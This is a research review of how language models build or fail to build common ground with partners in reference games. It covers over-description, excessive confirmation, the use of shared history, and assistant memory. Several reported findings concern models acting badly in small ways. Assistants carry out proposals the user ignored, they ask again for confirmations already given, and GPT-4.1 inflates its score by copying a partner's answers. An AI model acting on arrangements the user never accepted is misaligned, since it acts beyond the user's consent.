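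People also give more detail than they need, and they may be right to. If there is one small pin on the table, "the small pin" identifies it, but speakers routinely say "the small blue pin". They are much less likely to add a size when the colour is enough. Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, explain both habits by dropping the assumption that a word is either true or false of an object. People are more likely to disagree about whether a pin is small than about whether it is blue.

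Their simulated listener chooses among a big blue pin, a big red pin and a small blue pin. A size word scores 0.8 for an object it describes and 0.2 for one it doesn't, while a colour word scores 0.99 and 0.01. In their table, the listener picks the small blue pin with a probability of 0.48 after "small" and 0.50 after "small blue". These figures come from exponentiating the scores before normalising them. Normalising them directly, as in the paper's formula, gives 0.67 and 0.80. Either way, the redundant colour word helps. A redundant size word helps very little or not at all, because the colour word already distinguishes the object well.

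The simulated speaker weighs the logarithm of the listener's probability against a penalty for the words used, a variant of the utility above. With no penalty and a strong preference for the more informative phrase, the small gap between 0.48 and 0.50 makes the speaker say "small blue" 79% of the time. An earlier study found the same rate in people, but Degen and colleagues chose the scores to match it, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

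Degen and colleagues studied human speakers, but there are some reasons to extend their argument to language models. A model may misread a picture, so if it is uncertain about the lining, also describing the lids and the handle gives the matcher something else to go on. It may lack information about whether its partner is a person or another model. In the basket task, the director also could not see the extra baskets in the matcher's pool, so it could not tell which details would rule them out. Asking a question after each placement protects against the same risks.

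Preventing misunderstanding is a good explanation for detailed descriptions in the first round, but a much weaker one in the fourth. By then the matcher may have found the same basket three times, so a speaker who added detail only to prevent misunderstanding could safely drop most of it. The explanation holds only if the doubt persists, for instance because the model is as uncertain about each new image as it was about the first.

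*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) helps separate these possibilities with a text-only reference game. Each target is the name of an everyday item, such as a dustpan, and the speaker has to describe the item without using its name. If a model fails to shorten its descriptions in this game, the risk of a misread picture can't be the reason, but the risk that the listener won't understand still could be.

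The insurance explanation is easily confused with the free-words explanation, because a speaker who faces no penalty for length will add detail for even slight protection against misunderstanding. Adding a reasonable penalty for length separates the two. If the extra detail is sensible insurance, it should still be worth including.

### The experimenters asked for it

The instructions that Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 could have produced much of what they observed. These instructions encouraged confirmation and required the director to fill in a form before each message. The director had to enter the features that set the target apart, the baskets that the matcher might confuse with it, and a plan for ruling those out. The message was supposed to emphasise the same features. The form was identical in every round and had no field for the words that had worked before. The faulty line saying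 that earlier feedback showed different baskets gave the director another reason to treat each basket as new.

The matcher's form had a field for a question, and the instructions told the matcher to fill it in even if it saw only one plausible basket, to confirm a key feature of its choice. After placing a basket, the matcher had to announce the placement and ask the question "if needed". A model that had just written a question might well send it.

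However, the same instructions also told the director to be concise and prefer short turns, and the model did not do so. One experiment's forms also cannot explain long descriptions in other experiments. Hua and Artzi's first instructions, for example, explained the game without mentioning efficiency. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that such detailed instructions can have unintended effects on a model, but they do not regard them as the main cause.

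### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can try to separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. They can rewrite the prompt to ask for brevity or to remove the requests for confirmation. They can remove the shared history by withholding the earlier rounds, or by comparing real partners with speakers who described the same objects in different conversations. They can also train a model to prefer short messages that succeed, or pair a model with a person instead of another model. The table gives the results to expect if each explanation were the only cause.

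| Explanation | Changed prompt | Removed history | Price on words | Human in place of a model partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No representation of common ground | Messages get shorter, but without regard to what this partner already knows | Little changes, because the model was not using the history | Messages are short from the start and fail more often | No worse than two models, and perhaps better, because the person can compensate |
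| Free words | A request for brevity works, because it gives the model a reason to save words | Descriptions stay long, but partners share less wording | Messages get shorter over the rounds and still succeed | Descriptions stay long, and the person understands them |
| Different ways of seeing and naming | Short messages work between copies of a model but not with people | People lose more than copies of a model, which name things alike anyway | Short names work for partners who see things as the model does | Accuracy and shared wording fall |
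| Insurance | Short messages cause errors, mostly with objects that look alike | Descriptions get longer and checks more frequent | The model drops details that no longer help and keeps those that prevent errors | More detail and checking until the person has proved reliable |
| Experimenters' instructions | Excess detail and checking disappear with the lines that asked for them | Little changes while the instructions stay the same | Little changes while the instructions still ask for detail and checks | The model behaves the same with either partner |

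Some of these predictions depend on how strictly one takes the explanation. If models just haven't learned to represent common ground, training that penalizes extra words might teach them to, because a short message succeeds only when the speaker has correctly judged what the partner will understand. If the architecture prevents models from representing common ground, as Sterken and Kirkpatrick suspect, such training should fail.

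Several of these explanations can be true at once. The descriptions could be long because extra words take the model no effort, while the questions come from the matcher's form. A person could also struggle with the descriptions because the model describes shapes where people see a skater. In that case, a new prompt that stops the questions would show where they came from but wouldn't explain why the descriptions are long.

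## Whether the experimenters' instructions caused the confirmations

Almost every kind of confirmation in GPT-5.2's transcripts matches a line in the instructions it received. Zeng and colleagues print these instructions in an appendix, along with the task description they gave to people, so readers can compare what each group was told to do with what it wrote.

### What the instructions asked for

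People and models read the same short task description, which did not mention confirming. It explained the two roles, said that the matcher asks clarifying questions "if needed", and let the partners write back and forth as much as they needed.

Only GPT-5.2 received the requests described earlier to encourage confirmation, announce placements and write a question before each message. A message at the start of every round also told the director to describe one basket and then wait for the partner to confirm. The matcher had to explain which features it was using to narrow down the choice and indicate when it was ready to move on. The researchers suggested phrases such as "I think I found it", which opens the matcher's first reply in their sample dialogue between two models.

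Zeng and colleagues say that their prompt suggested confirming when necessary, and that the models confirmed routinely, regardless of need. Only the line telling the matcher to ask its question "if needed" fits that description. The instructions for the director to encourage and await confirmation, and for the matcher to announce its placements, were unconditional.

The fourth-round exchange about the picnic basket shows how closely the models followed these lines. It runs to 132 words:

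| Part of the exchange | Words | Matching instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The director describes the basket | 45 | Describe its distinctive features |
| The director adds "confirm when you've got it" | 5 | Encourage the matcher to confirm |
| The matcher announces the placement and repeats the description | 27 | Announce the placement and explain the features used |
| The matcher asks whether it has the right basket | 26 | Write a question and ask it if needed |
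| The director says yes and describes the basket again | 29 | Answer the matcher's questions |

About two-thirds of the words in this dialogue ask for or give confirmation, and the instructions called for each part of that confirmation. The researchers chose the dialogue to illustrate a failure, so the share may be lower elsewhere, but the example shows that confirmation can make up much of a conversation.

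The instructions don't justify the exchange. The matcher asked whether this was the basket with the open flap and not a flat, lidded one, nearly the same question it had asked in each of the first two rounds. It had placed the basket correctly every time. The words "if needed" in the instructions allowed it to skip the question, and a person would probably have done so.

### What the number of turns shows

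Pairs of models took about as many turns in the fourth round as in the first, which Zeng and colleagues also take as a sign that the models kept confirming too much. The researchers count everything one partner writes before the other replies as one turn. The model director had to describe one basket per message and wait for an answer, so a pair that followed the instructions could hardly take fewer than 24 turns for the twelve baskets, with one description and one reply for each.

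| Pair | Turns, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Words per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (18 pairs) | 29.5 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 28.4 | 46–49 |
| Simplified instructions | 26 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 38–45 |
| Low reasoning | 28 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 44–49 |
| Medium reasoning | 26 | 26 | 24 | 28 | 49–52 |
| High reasoning | 44 | 44 | 38 | 38 | 45–48 |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 28 | 31 | 29 | 25.5 | 32–40 |
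| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 26 | 25 | 26 | 25 | 44–48 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 31 | 25 | 27 | 27 | 52–56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 53 | 51 | 46 | 44 | 47–51 |

The last column shows the average number of words in each round divided by the average number of turns. Every row except the first is based on one or two sessions.

The pairs in the main experiment took four to six more turns per round than the minimum. A separate confirming exchange usually adds two turns, one for the director's answer and one for the matcher's reply, so the extra turns amount to two or three such exchanges. This left little room for the number of turns to fall. Human pairs cut theirs by about four a round. If the models had done the same from their starting point, they would have reached about 17 turns by the fourth round, well below the minimum their instructions allowed. Human pairs had no such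 rule, so a matcher could place a basket without typing anything, and a director could describe two baskets in one message.

In number of turns, the models resemble people who already know the objects. They used about two and a half turns per basket from the start, close to the basic exchange of a name and an "okay" that the tangram pairs reached only with practice. They differ from people mainly in the length of each turn. Even if the model pairs had kept to 24 turns a round, at 46 words each they would have written about 1,100 words, more than twice as many as the human pairs wrote in their first round.

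Not all of this excess is over-description, though. The matcher also confirms a description by repeating it, which lengthens a turn without adding one. A question at the end of a message adds no turn either if the director answers it in the same message as the next description. Counting turns therefore understates confirmation, and counting words does not separate it from description. To separate the two, someone would have to mark which words in the transcripts describe, which repeat and which ask. Zeng and colleagues have published the transcripts but say they have only started to analyse them.

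### Evidence that the instructions were not the only cause

The instructions alone don't explain how much the models confirmed, because the number of turns differed across models and settings. With low reasoning, GPT-5.2 took 24 turns in each of the last three rounds, too few for a separate confirming exchange about any basket. With high reasoning, it took 44 turns in each of the first two rounds, enough for about ten such exchanges. The extra turns did not clearly improve accuracy over the other reasoning settings.

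The pair took between 44 and 53 turns with Claude Opus 4.5 as director and GPT-5.2 as matcher, and between 25 and 31 when they swapped roles. The number of turns evidently depended a good deal on each model's own habits, not only on the instructions.

This evidence is weaker than the size of the differences suggests, partly because there were so few sessions. The pair with Claude as director also misplaced many baskets, so some of its extra turns may have been attempts to clear up real confusion. At the high reasoning setting, a model spends longer on each message and may follow its instructions more thoroughly, including the instruction to write a question every time. The prompt would then still be causing the extra turns.

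The models did not follow the instruction to be concise, so they did not do everything the researchers asked. This is weak evidence about whether they would have confirmed so often without being told to, because the requests to confirm were more specific. "Be concise but informative" leaves the writer to decide what is short enough, while a form with a field for a question calls for a definite action before every message.

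In the rabbit basket dialogue, which paired a human director with a model matcher, the model stopped asking confirmation questions after the second round, although its instructions and its form had not changed. Across all pairs with a human director and a model matcher, turns fell by almost six a round, more than between two people. So the model could treat the question as optional, and the claim that it confirms regardless of need is too strong for these pairs. However, these pairs started with the most turns, which left more room for a decline, and some of the decline may have come from human directors who, like the one in the rabbit dialogue, began answering the model's questions before it asked them.

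### What changed when the researchers changed the prompt

Pairs that received the simplified instructions still wrote more than 900 words in every round, but those instructions probably still included the requests to confirm and to explain features. Zeng and colleagues do not print the simplified version, and they mention removing only the communication norms and the reasoning step. In the full prompt, the lines about encouraging confirmation, waiting for it and explaining features are in a different part, among each role's basic responsibilities. If those lines stayed in, the researchers never tested models without a request to confirm.

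The simplified version does seem to have removed the form, including its question field. With this version, the pair took 24 to 26 turns, enough for at most one separate confirming exchange per round, and wrote about a quarter fewer words than the pairs in the main experiment. This would be expected if the form had prompted some of the questions. But GPT-5.2 at the low and medium reasoning settings also stayed close to 24 turns with the form, so the difference could easily be chance.

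In the same sessions, the director had no form asking for distinctive features and likely confusions, yet still used between 294 and 372 content words a round. That was about a quarter fewer than in the main experiment, but the number did not decline steadily from round to round.

For their June 2026 follow-up, Zeng and colleagues rewrote several of these instructions. They told the director that the same baskets came back in every round and that it should "Carry forward useful names and corrections". They also deleted the matcher's instruction to ask its confirmation question after a placement, but kept the field where it had to write one. Under this prompt, GPT-5.5 still gave full descriptions and went through what the researchers call "confirmation routines".

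The long descriptions remained after the researchers replaced the faulty line about different baskets, which is good evidence that the line didn't cause them. The result is much weaker evidence about over-confirmation, because the researchers removed only one of several requests to confirm. The director was still told to encourage confirmation and wait for it, and the matcher still had to explain the features it was using. The result therefore can't show what the models would do without any such requests.

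Excessive description and excessive confirmation can also occur separately. Wang and colleagues gave pairs of GPT-5 models a tangram task with instructions modelled on those for people. The models needed only about two turns per correct guess, fewer than the human pairs, but wrote about eight times as much in each turn. Over-description appears even in experiments that never asked for confirmation, and it persists after several changes to the prompt.

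The case for over-confirmation is narrower. The basket transcripts show that GPT-5.2, when told to confirm, often keeps confirming long after this stops being useful. That is a failure of judgement, because two people who had matched the same basket three times would hardly keep checking it. It is still unknown whether the model would confirm so much without being told to.

### An experiment that could settle the question

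The comparison between people and models in the basket study changes two things at once, the kind of player and the instructions. The four possible combinations are:

| | Task description only | Task description plus the lines about confirming |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 32 pairs, mostly brief replies such as "got it" | Not tested |
| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | Not tested | 18 pairs, with frequent repetition and questions |

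A factorial experiment would fill in all four cells, so researchers could separate the effect of the instructions from that of the player. The models would still need a way to place baskets, but the form could be limited to the basket and its position. Researchers would also have to remove the rule about waiting for confirmation from the first column, because it keeps the number of turns from falling below 24. Sessions between models are cheap, so researchers could also add and remove the request to encourage confirmation, the request to explain features and the question field one at a time to find out which matters.

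The experiment should also vary how useful a check is. Some baskets would closely resemble another basket in the matcher's pool, and others would be easy to tell apart from the rest. Without this variation, a low number of questions could reflect either good judgement or a model that never asks.

Researchers could borrow the design of *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a study of software agents. The study gave each agent a programming problem, either in full or with important details missing, and one of three instructions. The mildest was that the agent could ask questions if anything was unclear, and the strongest was that asking was critical to success. The table shows how two older Claude models responded.

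| | Mild | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5: asked although nothing was missing | 0% | 24% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5: failed to ask when something was missing | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4: asked although nothing was missing | 8% | 10% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4: failed to ask when something was missing | 44% | 42% | 18% |

Stronger encouragement made Sonnet 3.5 ask many needless questions, so an instruction can produce this kind of excess. The same wording made Sonnet 4 better at telling when a question was needed, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of the instructions. Asking for missing information differs from confirming what a partner has just said, but these results are a good reason to run the basket experiment with more than one model.

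Counting questions would still miss the matcher's repetitions. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents in longer dialogues, includes a checker that flags "excessive restatement" in the user's messages separately from verbosity, meaning that the user echoes the assistant's reply where a brief acknowledgement would do. Labelling similar restatements in the basket transcripts would show how much of a long turn is confirmation.

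The most informative condition may be one in which people receive the models' instructions, including a box where they must write a question before each message. If they still asked about the lid and the handle in the fourth round, much of the contrast that Zeng and colleagues found would be due to the prompt. If they asked at first but then went back to typing "got it", the instructions could not explain why GPT-5.2 kept asking.

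## Whether models use the history they share with a partner

Two people who both call a tangram figure "the dinosaur" may have agreed on the name, or the figure may just look like a dinosaur. Any two speakers who describe the same shape will use some of the same words, even if they have never talked to each other. Long descriptions share more words, because one that covers every colour and corner will almost certainly repeat something from any other. High word overlap is therefore weak evidence of a conceptual pact, as it was in the basket experiment by Zeng and colleagues.

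*Private Etymology* (2026), a paper on symbols that people and AI systems come to share, cites a 2003 study by Metzing and Brennan on how closely people associate a pact with the partner they made it with. Listeners can link an expression to the partner who used it, and may have difficulty when that partner unexpectedly switches to a different one. A good test of whether models use shared history therefore compares a partner with a stranger who has described the same objects just as often.

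### Replacing the partner with a stranger

Wang and colleagues made this comparison in June 2026 by constructing the strangers from existing conversations. Their human data came from KTH Tangrams, a published collection of spoken games played by 42 pairs of people. Both players see a board of 20 coloured tangram pieces, but only one, the director, sees which piece is the target. A correct guess earns a point and the players swap roles, while a wrong guess loses two points and the round continues. The same pieces come up as targets repeatedly.

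Forty-five pairs of GPT-5 instances played the game in writing. Each piece had a two-letter tag so that the matcher could report its choice. Neither model was allowed to mention a tag in conversation, and the session ended as soon as either did.

The researchers then built artificial pairs, separately for people and models:

1. Take a round from one real pair, such as one in which the director describes the dinosaur.
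2. Search another real pair's session for a round with the same target, no more than two rounds earlier or later in the session. If possible, it should also have a similar number of turns and the same outcome.
3. Treat the two rounds as one conversation and look for wording that the speakers share.
4. Do the same for the rest of the session with the same two real pairs, using each round only once.

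Both speakers in an artificial pair have experience with the target, but not with each other. If one real pair has settled on "the dinosaur" and the other on "the dragon", an artificial pair drawn from them has no name in common. If real partners share more wording than artificial pairs do, researchers can attribute the difference to the real partners' shared history.

To find shared wording, software collected the words and phrases that both speakers had used, discarded very common ones, and merged two phrases if at least 60% of the distinct content words across them appeared in both. For example, it counted "black curved hook" and "curved hook" as one expression because they share two of three content words, but kept "curved hook" and "hook" separate because they share only one of two. The main measure was the proportion of turns with at least one shared expression.

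| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs | 42 | 45 |
| Tokens per turn | about 7 | about 59 |
| Turns per correct guess, first 20 rounds | 3.93 | 2.03 |
| Turns per correct guess, whole session | 2.56 | 2.03 |
| Director's words when a piece is first the target | 29.0 | 71.7 |
| Director's words the second time | 15.3 | 69.1 |
| Content words late in the session, relative to the start | about 30% | about 90% |
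| Turns with shared wording, real pairs | about 20% | 98% |
| Turns with shared wording, artificial pairs | very few | 98% |
| Odds ratio, real against artificial pairs | 6.85 | 1.26 (not significant) |

In people, the odds of shared wording were almost seven times as high with the real partner as with a stranger. Between real partners, shared wording rose from about 10% of turns in the first few rounds to over 30% by the thirtieth, while in artificial pairs it stayed near zero. GPT-5's wording matched a stranger's about as often as its partner's, and the proportion did not rise.

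Wang and colleagues conclude that the models succeed by describing each piece exhaustively instead of forming pacts. Their evidence on length is strong. People cut their descriptions almost in half the second time a piece came up, while GPT-5 shortened its descriptions by less than 4%.

The evidence on wording is less clear, because almost any turn of 59 tokens will contain something that the partner has also said. Even in artificial pairs, 98% of turns counted as shared, so a real shared history could hardly raise the figure. The number of different shared expressions leaves more room for a difference. Real model pairs had about 5.7 per round, and artificial ones had 3.4. Some of this gap is probably due to the real sessions being longer, which gave words more chances to recur. But Wang and colleagues also found that real model pairs reused shared wording somewhat more than artificial ones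 in the middle rounds. They describe the contribution of shared history as marginal, which is more accurate than saying that the models made no use of it.

Artificial pairs were also matched more closely for models than for people. All the model pairs saw boards from a single human session, so both models in an artificial pair described exactly the same piece. The people in an artificial pair described pieces with the same outline, but the colour or size could differ. Replacing a human partner therefore removed some of the shared visual context as well as the shared history, which probably exaggerates the human odds ratio. The looser matching can't explain why shared wording tripled over the course of the human sessions.

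Two of the other results have simpler explanations than a failure to build on shared history. The models' 2.03 turns per correct guess could hardly have fallen, because the matcher had to announce "I know the answer!" before choosing. Human matchers could click on a piece without speaking, and did so in about three rounds out of ten. The matcher was also instructed to explain its choice, which encouraged it to repeat the description.

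The models' success rate also fell as sessions went on, probably because most or all of the failures were leaked tags, which by definition come at the end of a session. Every session ended when a model leaked a tag, and 45 of the 905 model rounds failed, exactly one for each pair. Wang and colleagues instead connect the decline with the growing importance of history in later rounds.

The experiment has other limits. It used only GPT-5, because GPT-4o kept leaking tags and a Llama model could not read them reliably. Because the model sessions ended early, a piece was the target an average of 1.72 times per session, compared with 3.93 times for people, so the models had fewer chances to shorten their descriptions. The people also spoke while the models typed, though people shorten their descriptions in typed games too.

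The instructions also set no penalty for using more words, as in the human version of the game. That may be why the descriptions stayed long, but it wouldn't explain why a partner's wording was no closer than a stranger's. This result is therefore evidence that the missing penalty isn't the only cause, though the evidence is limited because the measure was so close to its maximum. The result is equally consistent with a failure to represent common ground and with a difference in naming habits, because every stranger in the model comparison was another copy of GPT-5. Researchers could separate these two explanations by building artificial pairs from different companies' models, whose descriptions would overlap less to begin with.

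A study of grammar shows the same problem with long answers, using a measure on which scores aren't near the maximum. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) analysed everyday dialogues in which sixteen Llama and Gemma models had taken over one speaker's turns. It counted the grammatical patterns each reply shared with the turn before it and with an unrelated turn from another conversation.

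All the models shared more patterns with the real previous turn than with an unrelated one, so they responded to it, or at least kept to its topic. The versions tuned to follow instructions shared more with the real turn than the original human replies did. But they also shared more with unrelated turns than the untuned versions did, and their overlap rose less when the real turn replaced the unrelated one. Replies with more grammatical material have more chances to match any turn. After adjusting for this, Eberstadt found that tuning lowered the odds of reusing a given pattern by about 40%. Raw overlap alone would suggest that tuning made the models more responsive to the speaker.

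### Succeeding without agreeing on names

Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) studied three other models in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, though without artificial pairs. They used PhotoBook, a game in which two players talk to find out which of three photographs they both have. The photographs look alike and reappear in later rounds, so short names are useful. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each played 50 three-round games with a copy of themselves. The researchers compared these with games between people.

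| | Score out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game | Words per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 | 18.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 | 52.0 |

People exchanged many short messages, while the models wrote a few long ones. Still, the models adapted a little. All three used fewer words in the third round than in the first, although Claude and GPT-4o-mini used more in the second. The models also introduced less new wording for familiar photographs as the game went on, but the decline was steeper in people. There was no comparison with strangers, so it isn't clear how much of this change depended on the partner.

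Imai and colleagues also used an automatic score for how closely a text matches a picture. Over the rounds, the score fell for people, as one would expect if they were replacing descriptions with names, and rose for Claude. The score was unrelated to how well a pair did, so a fuller description evidently did not guarantee that the partner would know whether they had the same photograph.

The score of GPT-4.1, the best of the models, was partly inflated. Players mark each of their three photographs as common or different, so there are only eight possible answers, and in 56 of 150 rounds the correct answers for both players were the same. In those rounds, a player could get full marks by copying a partner's correct answer, without understanding anything. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points more (out of 6) in them than in the other rounds, while people scored about the same in both. When the researchers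 told the model not to reveal its guesses, the advantage shrank to 0.26 points.

The revised instructions also made GPT-4.1's dialogues more concise, so some of the original behaviour could be changed simply by asking. Imai and colleagues suspect that the rest is related to training data, which contain millions of captions for single images but almost no dialogues in which partners work together over several rounds. Caption writers share no history with their readers, and a model that has learned from captions may keep describing pictures as if it shared none with its partner.

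Other pairs of models have also failed to develop names. According to *TRACE* (2026), a paper on identifying tangrams from descriptions, Zhao and Conwell tested five leading models in 2025 and found no conventions comparable to those of people, whose accuracy rose from 78% to 96% over six rounds. However, the model pairs that Jones and colleagues studied did improve.

### Following a history as a reader

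A model that keeps writing long descriptions might still use the history to understand other people's short ones. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models the role of overhearer, using recordings of ten pairs of students from 2001. The recordings had never been published, so the models could not have seen them in training. Each pair had matched ten baskets in four rounds and ten dogs in another four, without error. They used about half as many words in the second round as in the first.

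Seven models read the transcripts and tried to put the pictures in the right order, with three extra pictures among the candidates. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged between 46% and 77%, depending on the round and the pictures. None of the three models with downloadable weights got above 43%.

The students' perfect record isn't a fair standard, because matchers can ask questions and overhearers can't. In a 1989 experiment by Schober and Clark, which used different materials, human overhearers got about 80% right in the first round and 90% in the fourth. Those who began listening in the third round got only 68% to 73%.

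Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the models did not consistently improve as they read more of a pair's conversations. The results for the larger models can be read more favourably. When the four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read all the rounds in order, their accuracy rose significantly in six of eight cases, by 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points per round, compared with about 3.3 points for the human overhearers. The trends were less reliable when the models started from the second or third round, but there were also fewer rounds from which to estimate them.

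Comparing early and late starts is close to the artificial-pair method, because it removes the earlier history but leaves the later conversations the same. With the baskets, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o lost about four percentage points of accuracy for each round they missed at the start. Claude also lost about three points with the dogs. The other five models showed no benefit from starting early. Two of the stronger models of early 2025 could therefore make some use of other people's shared history, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the architecture rules it out.

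The models' abilities were limited, and follow-up tests suggest that keeping track of the conversation was a large part of the problem. GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B generally did better when given one object's description at a time, by 13 to 17 points in three of four comparisons. When GPT-4o received all four transcripts and sets of pictures at once, its accuracy from the second round on fell by 14 to 26 points. Revealing the correct answers after each round did not help either model. All seven models are now old, and newer ones may give different results with longer inputs.

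### Shortening along with the user

People also adjust their descriptions to what they know about a listener before the conversation starts, as the Boston pedestrians did when they heard a rural accent. Psychologists call this audience design. In *Efficient Audience Design in LLMs*, Ryskin, Gawel and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 to describe photographs of landmarks in New York and San Francisco. In some requests the user claimed to live and work in the city, and in others the user claimed to come from an isolated region and never to have been abroad.

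All three models wrote shorter descriptions for locals than for strangers. GPT-4o averaged 75 words for locals and 88 for strangers, and GPT-4-turbo averaged 126 and 165. Descriptions for locals also included more proper names, such as "Rockefeller Plaza". When the user wanted to draw the scene from the description alone, most of the difference in length disappeared, which makes sense because someone drawing a building needs its shape more than its name. The models could use what users said they knew and adjust their descriptions to the purpose of the request.

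The next experiment tested whether models use knowledge that builds up during a conversation. A user showed GPT-4o or GPT-4-turbo a row of five photographs and asked how they were arranged, then sent the same photographs twice more in a different order. Both models' answers became shorter, much as people's do. GPT-4o used about 40 fewer words in its second answer, and GPT-4-turbo about 68 fewer.

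But the user's messages had become shorter too. In another version, the researchers kept them at roughly the same length, and GPT-4-turbo's second answer was only 34 words shorter than its first. With sixteen photographs and messages of constant length, GPT-4o's second answer was 34 words longer than its first. Ryskin and colleagues suggest that the models mainly matched the form of the input rather than shortening their answers to save effort.

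That is plausible, but the user's requests also differed between the two versions. In the first, the user asked in the second message how the pictures were arranged this time, and in the third whether the order had changed, which a model can answer in a word. In the version with constant length, the user asked the model to explain how the new arrangement compared with an earlier one, and a good answer to that has to describe both. The questions could therefore account for part of the difference. Measuring how much would require messages of different lengths that make the same request.

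The study also gave the models little reason to develop names. The user never had to pick out a picture and never accepted or rejected a description, so there was no agreement for the models to rely on. The study's clearest result is that models can tailor a description to a listener when they have been told what the listener knows, so their long descriptions in reference games can't come from a general inability to take the listener into account. In a reference game, however, they have to infer what the partner has learned from the partner's replies.

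### What remains after the conversation ends

An assistant that works for the same person over months faces a harder version of this task. It often can't read every earlier conversation in full, so it relies on a memory system that stores selected information and retrieves it later. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such systems preserve the difference between what the assistant proposed and what the user agreed to.

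In one of the 160 scenarios, the assistant offers to accept invitations from now on whenever the user's calendar is free. In one version of the history, the user tells it to make that the default. In another, the user ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks on a free evening. The assistant should accept the invitation directly in the first version and ask the user in the second. It scores only if it gets both right, so an assistant that always asks or never asks gets no credit.

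Chen and colleagues combined four small, inexpensive models with four memory systems. The best combinations got both cases in a pair right 23% of the time. Models given the complete history scored only 3% to 14%. However, a separate model that examined the complete histories correctly identified what the user had accepted in 81% of the pairs, so most errors with the full history occurred even though it contained the necessary evidence.

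With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek's model got 7% of the pairs right when its input contained only the content of the proposals, and 73% when the input also stated whether the user had accepted them. The model could use common ground that was stated explicitly, but it rarely inferred it from the dialogue while doing another task. This resembles the audience-design results, where models adapted to knowledge that the user had stated.

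The study concerns permission to act rather than what to call an object, but it includes a form of over-confirmation. In a complete assistant called OpenJarvis, the DeepSeek model asked in 89% of cases for confirmation that the user had already given. In another, called Hermes, it did so in 68%. With a Qwen model, turning on memory reduced these requests by 12 percentage points in OpenJarvis and 24 in Hermes, but it also made the assistants 11 and 14 points more likely, respectively, to carry out proposals that the user had ignored. Memory made the assistants more likely to act, but not much better at identifying when they should.

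One reason is that when Hermes and OpenJarvis stored a proposal the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user in 86% to 100% of cases. To fix this, the researchers added a ledger that lists who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies, along with a check before any consequential action. With the full history, the ledger and check together raised the share of correct pairs from 6% to 56% for DeepSeek and from 13% to 49% for Qwen. The check may account for much of the gain. In a comparison using one of the memory systems, adding the ledger to the checks clearly improved results for DeepSeek, but not for Qwen.

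Acceptance is harder to recognise in real conversations than in these scenarios. Chen and colleagues found 395 proposals in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Users explicitly accepted only 7% of them, carried on in a way that took the proposal forward in 41% of cases, and did not take it up in 24%. Clark and Schaefer count starting on the next relevant thing as an ordinary sign of acceptance, although that acceptance may cover only the task at hand. In a further test, assistants acted on the proposal 31% of the time when users carried on in this way, and equally often when users did not take it up.

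Users can also show over time how often they want an assistant to check with them. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated four users, each with 99 sessions over four months. The simulated users never stated their preferences outright, but reacted when the assistant asked too much, explained too much or acted too soon. Assistants with a memory system that searched past exchanges for relevant passages chose the right behaviour no more often than one with no memory. An assistant that kept notes in files did better, but also applied preferences in the wrong setting, for example by treating a rule for work as a rule for private life. Li and colleagues found an assistant's default habits hard to override even when it had the correct preference available.

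## Whether shorter messages let people and models understand each other

If long messages are the main thing that stops people from working well with a model, shortening them should help. Jones and colleagues tested this with a tangram game in two experiments, published in February 2026. They first compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 models, and mixed pairs of a person and GPT-5. They then prompted GPT-5 to write more like a person.

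### People, models and mixed pairs

Both partners worked from the same ten figures, all roughly human in shape. In each round a green box marked one figure for the director, who wrote a single description. The matcher could not reply and had to choose a figure from that description alone. Both then saw the marked figure and the matcher's choice, and they swapped roles for the next round. Over 50 rounds, each figure was marked five times, once in each block of ten rounds.

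GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting and received the same instructions as the people, plus rules for formatting its answers. People did not know whether they were playing with a person or a model, though 83% of those who played with GPT-5 said afterwards that it was an AI.

| | Two people | Two models | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first block | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Accuracy, late in the game | 93% | 99% | about 70% |
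| Words per description, first block | 20 | 58 | in between |
| Words per description, last block | 6 | 56 | about 30 |
| Descriptions by analogy ("the ice skater") | 68% | 5% | 24% |
| Descriptions by geometry | 12% | 38% | 23% |
| Descriptions mixing the two | 13% | 57% | 52% |

The pairs of models beat the mixed pairs by a wide margin, whereas the mixed pairs should have won if tracking a partner's beliefs mattered most.

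The model pairs also kept writing long descriptions when they understood each other almost perfectly. By the fourth block they hardly ever made mistakes, yet they wrote almost as much as at the start. Misunderstanding therefore can't explain why their descriptions stayed long. GPT-5 more likely had no reason to shorten them.

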